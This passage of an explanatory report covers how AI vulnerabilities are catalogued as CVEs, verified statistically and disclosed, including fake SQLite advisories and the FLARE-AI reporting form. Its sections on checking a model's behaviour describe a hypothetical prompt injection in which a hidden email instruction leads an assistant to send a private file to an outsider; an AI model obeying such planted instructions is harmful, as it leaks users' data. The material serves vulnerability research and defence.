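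Both flaws harmed confidentiality, and the supplier could fix each without any action by its customers. The rules give no reason why only one should have an ID. Since the central rule on assignment is only a recommendation, whether a flaw gets an ID depends on whether the supplier wants to publish a record or somebody else asks for one. A buyer who compared the two assistants by their CVE records would therefore penalize Microsoft for publishing one.

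### Should a model have CVE IDs of its own?

Most flaws that clearly qualify for a CVE ID are in the software around a model. NVIDIA's post *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* argues that CVE IDs should generally be limited to such software.

NVIDIA argues that a model's weights are a file of numbers that does nothing until a framework loads it. It contends that people who propose a CVE ID for a model are usually describing one of three things: a fault in the software that loads or serves the model, a supply-chain problem such as tampered weights, or a statistical property such as a tendency to memorise training data. In NVIDIA's view, the software fault belongs in a record about the software, people should handle tampering by checking where files come from, and the statistical property is not a vulnerability.

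The post compares attacks on models to blind SQL injection, in which an attacker sends crafted queries through a poorly secured website and recovers the contents of its database one bit at a time. The database works as designed, and the fault is in the website that passes the queries on. NVIDIA applies the same reasoning to model theft, where an attacker who copies a model by querying it has exploited a service that allowed unlimited queries or returned too much detail, such as the raw scores behind each answer. Application operators should also watch for queries that extract training data, and should detect or limit adversarial inputs.

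NVIDIA proposes deciding whether a model deserves a CVE ID by asking whether it has failed at its intended task in a way that violates a security property, and whether the problem is specific to that model, so that an ID would help users find and repair it. For nearly all attacks, NVIDIA answers no to both questions. The exception is deliberate poisoning, because a backdoor in a particular weights file is reproducible and people can track the file. Even then, NVIDIA often prefers supply-chain checks to an ID.

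The practical part of this argument is persuasive. The records for PyTorch, GitLab and Strands each identify what an administrator needs to replace. A record stating that image classifiers can be fooled would make a scanner flag every image classifier in the company, every day, with no version to upgrade to. CISA had suggested that AI engineers use something like the CVE system for model vulnerabilities. StackAware, a company that advises on AI risk, raised a similar objection to this in its podcast episode *How should we track AI vulnerabilities?*, saying that CVE records already create a lot of noise and that the unpredictable output of AI systems would make this worse.

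NVIDIA's position is weaker as a reading of the CVE rules. NVIDIA describes CVE IDs as a way to track discrete weaknesses that somebody can fix, but the rules don't require a fix to be available or the problem to be unique to one product.

The comparison with databases also has a weakness. Programmers can reliably stop a database from treating a visitor's text as a command, but they have no equally reliable way to stop a language model from treating a document as an instruction. Assigning every such failure to the application may therefore hold its developer responsible for a fault that she can reduce but not remove. Some models are also more susceptible than others. If a developer retrains a model so that it no longer reveals a particular set of memorised passwords, an ID for the old version would help users replace it with the new one. That case would arguably satisfy NVIDIA's second question.

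In *Bridging Cybersecurity and AI*, the security company Palo Alto Networks calls for new standards for AI vulnerabilities within trusted frameworks such as the CVE Program. The proposal leaves open which flaws these standards would cover.

Spring, Galyardt and colleagues (2020) had already explored the question as a thought experiment in *On managing vulnerabilities in AI/ML systems*. They asked what would change if flaws in learning algorithms, or in individual trained models, received CVE IDs, and traced the consequences from discovery to the user's response. They noted that the existing system already handled ordinary programming errors in machine-learning libraries, citing a 2018 TensorFlow vulnerability, and focused on the flaws it did not handle.

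Their analysis distinguishes four levels at which a product can be vulnerable. A configuration flaw exists in one badly set-up installation. An implementation flaw exists in the code that a supplier distributes, and most CVE IDs describe flaws of this kind. A protocol flaw exists in the agreed design that several suppliers follow, so every faithful implementation inherits it. An algorithm flaw affects every protocol and program that relies on the algorithm. Many of the attacks that NVIDIA calls statistical properties would be algorithm flaws in this scheme.

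CVE-2004-2761 is a precedent for giving an ID to a flaw in an algorithm. It covers a weakness in MD5, which computes a short fingerprint of a file. Researchers found practical ways to make two different files with the same fingerprint, so that one could pass for the other. Spring and colleagues thought the MD5 attacks of 2008 were probably the last time the system had to deal with an algorithm flaw. The current CVE rules cite the same record as an example of advances in computing power turning something once acceptable into a vulnerability. CNAs may therefore treat a flaw in an algorithm as a vulnerability, at least in principle.

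Academic researchers knew a great deal about flaws in learning algorithms but had no clear channel to the people who ran the systems. CVE IDs were expected to improve communication because security teams organise their work around them and can easily overlook a flaw without one, even if hundreds of papers describe it. The NVD accepts only entries that have a CVE ID, and many scanning tools look up which IDs apply to the software they find. Spring and colleagues observed that when US government rules require agencies to patch all known vulnerabilities, people usually take "known" to mean listed in the NVD.

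The MD5 precedent does not extend easily to machine learning. Programmers who learned that MD5 was unsafe could switch to a stronger algorithm, but there is no comparable replacement for an image classifier that is open to adversarial images. Spring and colleagues distinguish a fix, which removes the vulnerable code or retires the system, from a mitigation, which only reduces the damage, and they expected machine-learning systems to need both. For most algorithm flaws today, a CVE ID could point only to mitigations or to retiring the system. Such an ID might still help a hospital decide whether to rely on a classifier, but it would be of little use to a tool that looks for missing updates.

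Bieringer and colleagues go further, arguing that applying existing reporting methods to AI security is "doomed to fail". Their objections concern attacks on models and data, and they do not dispute that CVE records are useful for libraries such as TensorFlow.

The first is secrecy. CVE records, they argue, describe publicly available software that others can inspect, whereas companies keep their models and training data confidential to protect their intellectual property. Outsiders therefore have difficulty reproducing flaws, and a company may be unable to share the evidence without revealing its model. Closed-source software presents the same difficulty, yet its suppliers have received CVE IDs for decades without publishing their code, and Microsoft published one for Copilot. Secrecy matters more for verifying a flaw than for deciding whether it qualifies for a CVE ID.

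Their second objection is that nobody is clearly responsible for the vulnerability. If an application built on another company's model leaks data after a prompt injection, the application's developer can blame the model, and the model's developer can blame the application. The CVE rules partly address this by letting a CNA assign an ID to the product in which it can show the harm, as happened with GitLab. The flaw is then catalogued, but the question of who should repair the model remains open.

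The most serious objection is that an attack technique often works on many models at once. The CVE counting rules can handle shared code and specifications, but two image classifiers may share neither and still fail on the same altered picture. A CNA would have to choose between one ID for all such models and a separate ID for each model someone has tested. Bieringer and colleagues add that researchers do not yet know what information a report needs for others to generalise from it. They propose an independent third party to oversee AI security reporting and guide the organisations involved, and they expect agents to make the existing gaps worse.

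Unsafe loaders, assistants that leak data and agents that skip a consent check all have CVE records that users can act on, so "doomed to fail" is too strong for these flaws. The phrase better describes attempts to record a general susceptibility to adversarial inputs, because the CVE system identifies products by name and version.

### The CVE AI Working Group

The CVE Program has been trying to write its own guidance since 2024. According to the notes of an August meeting (CVE Program, 2024), the AI Working Group began informally, when a few extra meetings after a vulnerability conference grew into a regular one. Board members pointed out that they had never voted to create a working group or seen a charter, and they asked for a vote and a charter.

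By December 2024 the group had 30 members and had prepared a survey on which AI flaws should qualify for an ID. One Board member pressed for clear limits soon, warning that outside organisations might otherwise define the scope of CVE in AI, with inconsistent results. In early January 2025 the group was drafting a document for the Board. Once the Board agreed on it, the document would form the basis of advice to CNAs.

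The survey asked the group's members about specific cases and produced "surprisingly mixed results", according to the CVE Program's *CVE Board Meeting Notes* (2025). The group was also still working out its terminology, including how a model, a system, an architecture and a parameter differ. These distinctions matter because a CNA has to name the vulnerable product when it assigns a CVE ID.

By October 2025 the document had become a draft playbook for organisations that release products containing AI. It covered unsafe deserialization of models and prompt injection, and was meant to clarify when such flaws should receive IDs. The group stressed that most problems arise in applications of AI models rather than in the models themselves. This position is close to NVIDIA's but does not exclude models from the catalogue. The Board had not yet decided whether to publish the playbook as a white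 paper or a blog post. Members also supported adding worked examples of assignments to the program's website.

There is no clear sign that the program has published a final version of the playbook. The August 2026 operational rules list six other documents that CNAs may need to consult, but not the playbook, and the revision history for that edition lists no new criteria specifically for AI. The Board has also referred a broader question to the working group and to CNAs in general, about the minimum requirements for an ID in borderline cases and whether to show a record's validation status separately from the "disputed" tag. The program held a forum on AI in July 2026, but it was about the growing number of vulnerabilities that AI tools help people find in software of all kinds (CVE Program, 2026).

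For now, CNAs have to apply general rules to cases on which the CVE program's specialists disagreed. In unclear cases, a finder can cite rule 4.4.3, under which the CNA should assign an ID if it cannot reach a clear decision.

### How many CVE records concern machine learning

In *AI-related Vulnerabilities within CVEs*, presented at the AISec workshop, Maugeri (2025) attempted to count the AI-related vulnerabilities among about 128,000 CVE records from 2021 to 2025. Maugeri sorted the records with a system of several AI agents in an actor-critic arrangement, in which one part proposes an answer and another criticises it. The system classified each record as unrelated to AI, a traditional vulnerability in the AI supply chain, or "adversarial AI", meaning a threat of the kind described in NIST's taxonomy of attacks on machine learning. It then matched the adversarial records to the categories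 of that taxonomy.

| Class | Share of all records | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| AI supply chain | 1.05% | 1,340 |
| Adversarial AI | 0.52% | 670 |
| All AI-related | 1.57% | 2,010 |

The numbers in the last column are calculated from the rounded percentages. About two-thirds of the AI-related records describe conventional faults in the software used to build and run models. Records with adversarial implications have become more common since 2024, but some categories of the NIST taxonomy still have few records.

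These figures depend on the classifier's accuracy, which Maugeri's abstract does not report. Even a low error rate matters because the classes are so small. If the classifier had wrongly labelled 0.5% of the unrelated records as adversarial, it would have added about 630 false cases, nearly as many as the entire adversarial class. Maugeri recommends that future studies use stronger language models and read the full advisories as well as the short CVE records, which often leave out how an attack works.

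A low count of CVE records for adversarial attacks is also poor evidence that such attacks are rare. CNAs should refuse an ID for many evasions of imperfect detectors, and they have no settled way to record a weakness common to all models. Suppliers of hosted assistants can fix a flaw without requesting an ID.

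## How a reported vulnerability is verified

A CVE ID shows that a CNA had reasonable evidence of a vulnerability, but that evidence may be only what the finder wrote in a form. Coopersmith (2026), in *Rejected CVE reports against SQLite, libraw, ESP32-audioI2S*, explains that MITRE and most other CNAs that assign IDs for other people's code trust the person requesting the ID to have checked the facts, because they often lack the money to check reports themselves or cannot get the software they would need. Readers who see a vulnerability described as "verified" therefore still need to find out who checked it and how.

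### What "verified" can mean

People call a vulnerability "verified" in at least four situations. The finder may have a reproduction, a series of steps that triggers the flaw on their own machine. The supplier may have confirmed the flaw. A third party may have repeated the finder's steps and got the same result. Or investigators may have seen attackers using the flaw.

A reproduction shows that the flaw occurs in at least one setup, which may be an unusual one. The supplier knows the code better and can say which versions are affected and whether the behaviour was intended. If the supplier admits the flaw, that is good evidence, since it has little to gain from inventing flaws in its own product. A fix without an admission is weaker evidence, because the maintainers may not have confirmed that the flaw exists. Madison Ficorilli of GitHub told a conference in August 2026 that a mistaken report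 can be so convincing, and take so long to judge, that maintainers may find it easier to fix the supposed fault than to find out whether it exists (Cybersecurity Dive, 2026).

A third party can catch mistakes made by the finder or the supplier. But if a model runs only on its supplier's machines, outsiders may be unable to repeat a test once the supplier changes the model.

When investigators see attackers using a flaw, they know it works in at least one real installation, but they can still be wrong about which of several flaws an intruder used. The different kinds of evidence can arrive in any order. For example, attackers were breaking into exposed Ray servers while Ray's supplier, Anyscale, maintained that the behaviour the attackers relied on was intended.

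### Checking a flaw in code

Suppose a developer of Larder, a fictional library, receives a report that version 2.1 runs code hidden in model files. She installs that version from the official release on a clean machine, because a modified copy or a leftover component could produce the same effect. She records the configuration and checks whether the fault appears with the default settings or only after a user changes them.

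She then looks for a reachable path, a route by which an attacker's data can get to the faulty code. If no outside input can get there, the fault is an ordinary bug that nobody can exploit. In Larder the path is short, since the user opens a file and the loader runs its contents.

Her test should be as small as possible. She makes a tiny model file whose hidden code only creates an empty file called "test". If that file appears when she loads the model, the hidden code ran. She also loads the same model without the hidden code, to make sure nothing else creates the file. She then repeats the test on older releases to find out which versions to list in the CVE record.

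After writing the fix, she runs the same test on version 2.2 and tries close variants of the file she was sent, because a hasty fix may block only that file. She also checks that ordinary models still load.

One run of each test is nearly enough, since the same file has the same effect every time. The person verifying the report would have to repeat the test many times for faults in code that depend on the timing of several processes, because these show up only occasionally. Faults in language models normally show up only occasionally too, so they also require repeated tests.

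### Checking a model's behaviour

Courier is an invented email assistant built on a language model. A researcher sends a test account an email containing a hidden instruction, then asks Courier to summarise the inbox. In some runs Courier sends a private file to an outside address, and in others it only writes the summary. Language models usually pick their words partly at random, so the same input can lead to different actions.

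For anyone else to repeat the test, the researcher has to record a good deal more than the email:

- the exact version of the model and the date, because a supplier can change the model behind a product name
- the system prompt, which contains the developer's standing instructions to the model
- the settings, especially the temperature, which controls how random the choice of words is
- the tools Courier could use, and what each had permission to do
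- the number of trials and the result of every one, including the failures

She should also decide in advance what counts as a success, such as the test file arriving at the outside address. A reply stating that the file will be sent is not enough, because Courier may never send it. Every trial should start in a new session so that earlier exchanges cannot influence it, and she needs some runs without the hidden instruction for comparison.

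Say that the attack succeeds in 14 of 50 runs, or 28%. The true rate could be somewhat higher or lower, and the Wilson interval is a standard way to estimate by how much. For an observed proportion *p* in *n* runs, its limits are

$$\frac{p + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \frac{z^2}{n}}$$

where *z* is 1.96 for 95% confidence. With *p* = 0.28 and *n* = 50, this comes to (0.318 ± 0.130) / 1.077, so the interval runs from about 17% to 42%. If many researchers repeated the whole experiment, about 95% of the intervals they calculated would contain the true rate.

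A single well-documented success is enough to show that the leak can happen. The success rate matters when the supplier tries to reproduce the leak. If the true rate is 28%, a supplier who makes five attempts has a 19% chance of seeing no leak and might close a valid report.

The supplier then changes Courier, and the same attack fails 50 times out of 50. The change almost certainly helped, because at the old rate the odds against 50 failures in a row are more than ten million to one. But the leak may still be there, since an attack that worked 5.8% of the time would still fail all 50 attempts in one experiment out of 20. At the usual 95% confidence, the supplier can claim only that the attack's success rate is below about 6%.

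To show with 95% confidence that the attack's success rate is below 1%, the supplier needs 299 runs in which the attack fails, the smallest *n* for which 0.99^*n* is less than 0.05. If the attack succeeds once, the supplier needs 473 runs in total, with no second success. A 1% rate can still be dangerous, since an attacker with 100 independent tries has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.99^100).

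| Success rate per try | Chance of a success in 10 tries | Chance of a success in 100 tries | Clean runs needed to rule out a rate this high |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28% | 96% | over 99.9% | 10 |
| 6% | 46% | 99.8% | 49 |
| 1% | 10% | 63% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 2,995 |

These figures assume that each try is independent and that the attacker repeats the same email. Attackers can reword an email that fails, which improves their odds, although the operator may notice the repeated attempts and block them. A finder who tries 40 wordings and reports only the best one will tend to overstate its success rate, because part of its lead over the others was luck. She can correct for this by testing that wording in a new set of runs.

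"Fixed" therefore gives less assurance for Courier than for Larder. The foundation can point to the line of code it removed, but Courier's supplier can only report how many attacks it tried and how many failed, unless it has removed the assistant's ability to send files.

### The invented SQLite vulnerabilities

In late July 2026, someone used a new GitHub repository to publish dozens of vulnerability advisories, many of them for SQLite, a small database library that other programs embed. A report about a machine-learning library with no CNA of its own could have taken the same route.

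*SQLite Critical CVEs or LLM Slopes* (Berger, 2026) describes how researchers at the security company JFrog tested six of the advisories. All six were for alleged use-after-free errors, in which a program keeps using memory it has already released. The researchers read the official source code of the named versions, compiled it in isolated environments, and ran each advisory's demonstration under a tool that detects memory errors. None of the demonstrations triggered a memory error. Two ran as normal queries and returned correct results, and another was not valid SQL, the language of database queries.

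The source code was stronger evidence against the advisories than the failed tests, which may have failed only because the tester used the wrong settings. Two advisories attributed flaws to functions that did not yet exist in SQLite 3.41.0, the version they named. One cited lines 3555 and 3575 of a file that is 2,706 lines long. Another listed a fix in version 3.51.3 to a file that the developers had not changed in that release.

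JFrog concluded that 54 of the 55 advisories in the repository were fabricated and that one contained a real bug. Berger gives detailed tests for only the six, so readers largely have to trust JFrog on the total. Two of the company's other arguments are weak. SQLite's security page listed none of the six, but it would also not list a real flaw that its developers had not yet heard about. JFrog also ran the advisories through a detector of AI-written text, which cannot show whether a vulnerability exists.

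Others independently reached similar conclusions. On 28 July, Nair (2026) opened an entry on the bug tracker of the Linux company Red Hat, where a colleague dismissed two of the reports as "completely bogus" less than five hours later. The next day, SQLite's lead developer, Hipp (2026), wrote in *Fake CVEs against SQLite* that a random sample had contained no valid reports. Hipp added that SUSE, another Linux company, had checked many of the reports with the AI model Claude, which also classified them as fabricated.

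By then some of the advisories had CVE records. According to Berger, MITRE does not verify who submits its public request form, so almost anyone can describe a vulnerability and propose a severity score. MITRE assigned the IDs, and the records went on to the NVD. Three of the six that JFrog tested had scores in the "critical" range, the highest 9.8 out of 10. CISA, which adds its own assessments to CVE records, agreed with the ratings. Red Hat first gave one of them the maximum score of 10 and lowered it to 7.6 a day later.

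Berger partly blames the failure on NIST, whose analysts examined incoming records by hand but cut back in February 2024 because of a surge in reports. Even before then, they probably would not have caught every fake, since no stage of the process requires anyone to see a working demonstration.

Coopersmith reported on 31 July that MITRE appeared to have rejected the whole batch, and Hipp confirmed on 4 August that the fake records were gone. If the advisory with the real bug also had a record, the mass rejection may have removed it too. According to Hipp, MITRE never contacted SQLite's developers. He also complained that it accepted reports without validation but demanded a lot of validation before taking one down. Another forum user suggested that SQLite become a CNA and control its own IDs, but Hipp looked at the instructions and decided that this involved too much process.

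The fakes were easy to expose because SQLite's source code is public and anyone can count the lines in a file. An invented report about a hosted chatbot would be much harder to disprove. If the leak supposedly happens in 2% of conversations, outsiders would need about 150 runs without a leak to rule it out, and the supplier may have changed the model in the meantime.

### Complaints about generated reports

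The CVE Program held a forum on 30 July, the day JFrog published its findings, and more than 700 people registered. Speakers and participants described much the same problem on a larger scale. Jessy Ayala, a researcher at the University of California, Irvine, had seen AI-assisted reports that exaggerated a flaw's severity or referred to files and functions that the project did not contain. Erick Galinkin of NVIDIA mentioned fabricated evidence and bugs that nobody could meaningfully exploit.

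Even accurate reports can be a burden. Stig Palmquist, who works on security for Perl's public archive, said generated reports are often so long that maintainers struggle to find the real flaw. Suppliers also receive reports of flaws they discovered themselves months earlier. The burden is greatest for volunteers, because the usual CVE procedures suit companies with a security team. Daniel Larson of CISA pointed out that CNAs of last resort depend on suppliers to judge technical claims, so when suppliers are overloaded, the people assigning IDs lose their best source of confirmation.

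Several participants observed that obviously bad reports were disappearing. Reports now tend to look professional whether or not they are right, so maintainers can no longer use clumsy writing as a warning sign. Speakers asked finders to confirm a flaw before reporting it and to send only what a maintainer needs to reproduce it, preferably with a test and a proposed patch. Ayala's team is building a tool, MINT, that checks whether the files and functions named in a report exist, then prepares a summary for a person to review. Checking that they exist would probably have stopped several of the fake SQLite reports.

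The organisers also polled participants. Some said they were receiving at least ten times as many reports as before. Most of those who commented on quality thought the share of useful reports had fallen, though a minority had seen it rise. People with strong complaints may have been more likely to attend, and the organisers treated the poll as a trial run for a broader survey.

### Evidence that the tools find real flaws

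SQLite also provides some of the best evidence that AI-assisted reports can identify real bugs. The blogger Voss points out that its release notes describe a huge rush of such reports after version 3.53.0 came out in April 2026. The developers published three further releases, and version 3.53.4 consisted mostly of fixes for bugs that AI tools had found. By August the reports had become fewer and less significant. The developers had little reason to credit AI tools with imaginary bugs, so the release notes amount to supplier confirmation, although many of the bugs may not have been vulnerabilities.

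Ficorilli described a similar experience at GitHub. She said the first four months of 2026 were full of inaccurate AI-generated reports, but then the models improved and most reports were valid. Because GitHub handles reports for a very large number of projects, her impression is stronger evidence than a single maintainer's.

The AI companies' figures are far larger and harder to interpret. In October 2026 Anthropic announced that partners using its Claude Mythos models had found at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities between April and July. Channel NewsAsia's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams* adds that Anthropic found another 5,500 in its own scans of open-source software, and that the company considers the totals an undercount. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Opens Its Strongest AI Models To More Cyber Defenders* (2026) reports that the partners' figures come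 from just 33 survey reports, and that the organisations sorted their findings in different ways. Some could therefore have required a working exploit before counting a vulnerability as verified, while others accepted an analyst's opinion.

*Policy Pulse* (2026), a newsletter on disclosure policy, relayed earlier figures from Anthropic that separated the stages more clearly. By May, the company had formally reported 530 high- and critical-severity bugs, and maintainers had patched 75. The other 455 could still be real, since maintainers were struggling to keep up and had asked Anthropic to slow down, but only the 75 had a supplier's response that outsiders could count. Anthropic listed another 1,129 disclosures separately as unvetted.

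News reports can also blur the distinction between reproduced and suspected vulnerabilities. In November 2026 OpenAI presented GPT-6 Cyber, a model that had worked on the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* (2026) cites one outlet that credited the model with exploits for 948 vulnerabilities and another that described patches for 948 "potential issues". Only the first account implies that the vulnerabilities were reproduced, since a potential issue may be no more than a suspicion.

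### The pilot for AI laboratories

The CVE Program is testing whether AI companies can check the vulnerabilities that their own models discover. Its *Frontier AI Researcher CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) Pilot* allows selected companies to assign CVE IDs to these vulnerabilities. Cybersecurity Dive reported in August 2026 that OpenAI and Anthropic had received temporary CNA status.

The pilot requires more than the "reasonable evidence" that satisfies the general rules. A participating laboratory must provide reproducible evidence and have a human validate the finding, and it should check the severity score where practical. It must give the type of weakness, which other CNAs may add later, and identify the product by pointing to a repository or download. At least two of the fake SQLite records had only "n/a" where product details belonged. The laboratory must also check for duplicates and,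 where feasible, propose a fix, unless the maintainers have said they don't want one.

If the supplier is a CNA, the laboratory is not allowed to assign the ID. Otherwise, the laboratory must tell the supplier that the supplier can get an ID from a CNA of its choice, and may publish a record itself if no CNA has done so after 72 hours. Three days is very little time for a volunteer to confirm a complicated flaw, so a record from the pilot could appear before anyone outside the laboratory has reproduced the finding. The same company would then have found the flaw, checked it and acted as the CNA.

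A human verifies the flaw by building the affected version and running the test. Accepting the model's explanation because it sounds plausible repeats the mistake that let the SQLite fakes through. The pilot's terms do not specify which of these counts as validation. Anthropic makes a related distinction in a disclosure policy that takes effect in January 2027. Its deadlines for suppliers will not apply to AI findings that no human has reviewed, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic Cuts Disclosure Deadline to 30 Days For Serious Bugs*.

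Lindsey Cerkovnik, who heads vulnerability response at CISA, suggested that the CVE Program may need leaders with AI expertise for the pilot, according to Nextgov/FCW's *A crucial cybersecurity system is getting a closer look from Congress* (2026). On 19 August, the CVE Board stressed that the pilot operates within the existing rules. The meeting minutes, which the CVE Program published in September, list a follow-up group to examine scope, duplicate findings and who gets credit for them, but give no results. The trial period is six months, and Nextgov/FCW described the pilot as "recently announced" in early August, so the formal review is probably due in early 2027. The CVE Program may then continue, change, expand, extend or end the pilot.

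## How finders, suppliers and users coordinate disclosure

A supplier that has confirmed a flaw has to get a fix or a warning to everyone who uses the product, preferably before attackers learn of the flaw. In coordinated disclosure, the supplier acknowledges the finder's private report and triages it, deciding whether it is in scope, how serious it is and who should work on it. The finder and supplier then agree on an embargo, a period when neither publishes anything, while the supplier prepares a fix and warns other companies. The advisory that ends the embargo normally credits the finder.

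Larder fits this sequence well because one foundation maintains the code and everyone who installs version 2.2 gets the same fix. Courier, the invented email assistant that can leak private files, fits less well. One company might have written the application and another trained the language model, while volunteers maintain the orchestration library that connects the two. Any of them may need to make a change to stop the leak, and the researcher who found it cannot tell from outside which one.

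### Finding a channel that accepts the report

The researcher first looks for a disclosure policy, for example by checking security.txt, a standard website file that lists where to send security reports. Many AI companies have no policy. Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, used product lists from the market-research firm Gartner to identify 264 companies that sell products with substantial AI capabilities. They found no reporting channel at 96 of the companies (36%). About 40% ran a bug bounty program, which pays for valid reports, and 16% accepted reports without paying. The other 21 companies gave only a contact address.

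Only 8% of model providers lacked a reporting channel, compared with 68% of companies selling data-science and machine-learning platforms. Piao and colleagues suggest that attackers may find these platforms harder to reach than a public chatbot. But the platforms can have unsafe loaders and missing access checks, which are the flaws the CVE system handles best, so the lack of channels matters even if fewer outsiders look for these flaws.

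Only 48 companies, or 18%, mentioned AI-specific flaws in their policies. The researchers extracted 140 statements from these policies, each accepting or excluding a type of flaw. The table gives the counts for some of the types.

| Type of flaw | Accepted | Excluded |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to data | 9 | 0 |
| Model extraction | 9 | 1 |
| Data poisoning | 6 | 1 |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 |
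| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
| Jailbreaks | 3 | 8 |
| Hallucination (invented facts) | 1 | 6 |

Companies were most willing to accept a flaw when they described it by its effect on security, such as one customer reading another's data. The researcher should therefore begin by stating that Courier sent private files to strangers, as in a request for a CVE ID.

The most common reason for excluding a flaw, which eight companies gave, was that it had no demonstrable impact. Seven considered the behaviour normal for a language model, five said such flaws could not be reproduced consistently, four considered the risk low enough to accept, and two said they had no way to patch the flaw. Google, for example, excluded jailbreaks partly because they affect only the user's own session and partly because preventing them completely may be infeasible.

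Google's first reason is a good one for a security team, but the lack of a patch is a weaker reason. It may justify refusing to pay for another example of a known problem, but customers can often protect themselves from an unpatched flaw if they know about it. Eight companies, including OpenAI, handle this by sending AI-related reports to a separate channel that pays nothing.

The study sorts the companies into 46 that clarify how to report AI flaws, 115 that do not mention the subject and 103 that it calls restrictive. Of those 103, 96 have no reporting channel and only seven explicitly refuse reports about AI. A company may still fix AI flaws that its policy does not mention. Cursor, which makes a programming assistant, has no mention of AI vulnerabilities in its policy but has fixed a prompt injection that let an attacker run code. The study is based on what companies had written by August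 2025, and some of them probably treat finders better or worse than their policies suggest.

### When several suppliers share a flaw

Even a well-written policy usually covers only one company's products. Piao and colleagues recommend that companies building on someone else's model either forward relevant reports to the model's developer or name the model and direct finders to the developer's policy. If Courier's supplier does neither, the researcher may not know that a second company is involved.

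She may also discover that the same hidden instruction works on assistants built on rival models. Longpre and colleagues report that researchers who had found flaws of this kind repeatedly asked them where to send their findings. Often the findings had to go to several places, each with its own form. Longpre and colleagues saw little evidence that AI developers share reports with competitors, even when the competitors' models could plausibly have the same flaw. If the researcher writes to only one company, the others stay exposed, and once that company publishes an advisory, attackers can try the same instruction on the other companies' assistants.

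A coordinator such as the CERT/CC can contact all the suppliers on the finder's behalf. The CERT/CC's parent, the Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University, set up an AI Security Incident Response Team (AISIRT) in August 2023, and the team became fully operational that October. It concentrates on AI systems that matter to defence and national-security organisations.

Lauren McIlvenny and Gregory Touhill of the institute presented the team's early lessons at the 2024 RSA security conference. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Share Lessons from the World's First AI Security Incident Response Team*, they concluded that AI vulnerabilities are cyber vulnerabilities and occur throughout a system. In one example, code for graphics processors (the chips that run most large models) could leak sensitive data from memory. They considered existing security procedures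 mature enough to adapt to AI. But the complexity of AI systems made triage and diagnosis harder, and good tools for finding the vulnerabilities did not yet exist. McIlvenny expected that at least a fifth of the team's structure would have to change.

CERT/CC staff described their experience of coordinating machine-learning cases in an August 2024 paper, which Longpre and colleagues cite as extending established disclosure practice to AI. CERT/CC had handled such cases before it had a specialist team. In 2019, the security company Skylight Cyber found a way around Cylance's machine-learning malware detector, and CERT/CC published a vulnerability note about it, although the flaw never received a CVE ID. A coordinator can therefore warn the public about a flaw that the CVE Program's rules exclude.

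More recently, the institute connected VINCE, the CERT/CC's case-management platform, to the new reporting system FLARE-AI. According to Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*, CERT/CC and AISIRT experts review the reports that come in through FLARE-AI. If a report warrants it, they arrange disclosure with the affected developers, suppliers and integrators (companies that build other people's models into their own products). McIlvenny says the team can examine a flaw across platforms, assign CVE IDs and publish vulnerability notes. The team still depends on suppliers' cooperation, because a coordinator cannot order anyone to fix a product.

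### FLARE-AI

FLARE-AI is an open-source web form that lets a finder describe a flaw once and send the report to several organisations. Longpre and colleagues presented it at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2026. To design it, they compared 12 existing reporting systems and consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations, including AI developers, security coordinators, incident databases and universities.

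Four of the 12 systems belong to AI developers: two to OpenAI and one each to Google and Anthropic. Three belong to the security bodies CERT/CC, CISA and MITRE. The remaining five collect or propose to collect reports about AI systems in general. The forms differ so much that filling in one saves a finder little work on the next.

| Form | Systems covered | Required fields | Total fields | Anonymous reports |
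|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, on the bounty platform Bugcrowd | OpenAI's | 4 | 7 | No |
| Anthropic, on HackerOne | Anthropic's | 5 | 9–20 | Yes |
| AI Incident Database | Any | 7 | 19 | Yes |
| CERT/CC | Any | 13 | 23–29 | Yes |
| CISA | Any | 18–20 | 28–45 | No |
| MITRE ATLAS | Any | 15 | 53 | No |
| FLARE-AI | Any | 6 | 17–30 | Yes |

Only three of the 12 existing systems allow anonymous reports. Nine offer a route to public disclosure, and eight have a process for sharing reports with other organisations. Developers told the researchers that they need to know which version of a model the finder used and whether the finder reached it through a website, a programming interface or another company's product, but most forms have a field only for the model's name. Only the CERT/CC's and Google's forms include a question about whether the finder has published the flaw or is about to. The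 answer largely determines how fast the recipient has to work.

Among the experts, finders asked for a short form and warned that a long one would discourage reports, while recipients wanted enough detail to reproduce and route each flaw. As a compromise, FLARE-AI requires six fields and shows the others only when they are relevant. Its first questions are whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone could use it maliciously, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. The first two answers determine which questions follow. If the flaw involves child sexual abuse material, the form stops the report and directs the user to the proper authorities, because even possessing or submitting the evidence may be a crime.

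These questions are hard to answer. A sample report in the paper describes a researcher extracting part of an OpenAI model by querying it, and classifies this research attack as malicious use that had already caused real-world harm. The experts had complained that the form's original term "real-world" was ambiguous, so the designers reworded the question to ask whether harm had already occurred.

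When the finder finishes, FLARE-AI produces a structured, machine-readable file. She can download it and handle it herself, in which case FLARE-AI's server keeps no copy. Otherwise, she picks recipients from a list that FLARE-AI suggests based on her answers. If the report names a particular model, the list includes its developer, along with suitable coordinators and incident databases. FLARE-AI then sends the report by email or directly into the recipients' systems, and can convert it into the formats that the CERT/CC and some databases use.

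For the Courier leak, the researcher could reach the application's supplier, the model's developer and the CERT/CC with one submission. She would need to choose recipients carefully, because anyone who receives an unpublished flaw can leak it. FLARE-AI is designed to give full technical details to developers and only public information to incident databases, which reduces this risk. Longpre and colleagues acknowledge that small developers may lack the resources to process machine-readable reports.

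There is little evidence yet of how well FLARE-AI works. During its development, security researchers used prototypes to report real flaws they had already found, and their complaints led to changes such as an "unknown" option for people who cannot identify the model. The study leaves to future research whether the form leads to more reports or faster repairs. Carnegie Mellon University describes the link to VINCE but does not say how many reports have come through it. The designers still have to extend the form to flaws that spread through fine-tuning (further training of an existing model), shared training data or dependence on another company's service, which are the cases where finders most need help working out whom to tell.

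### Acknowledgement and triage

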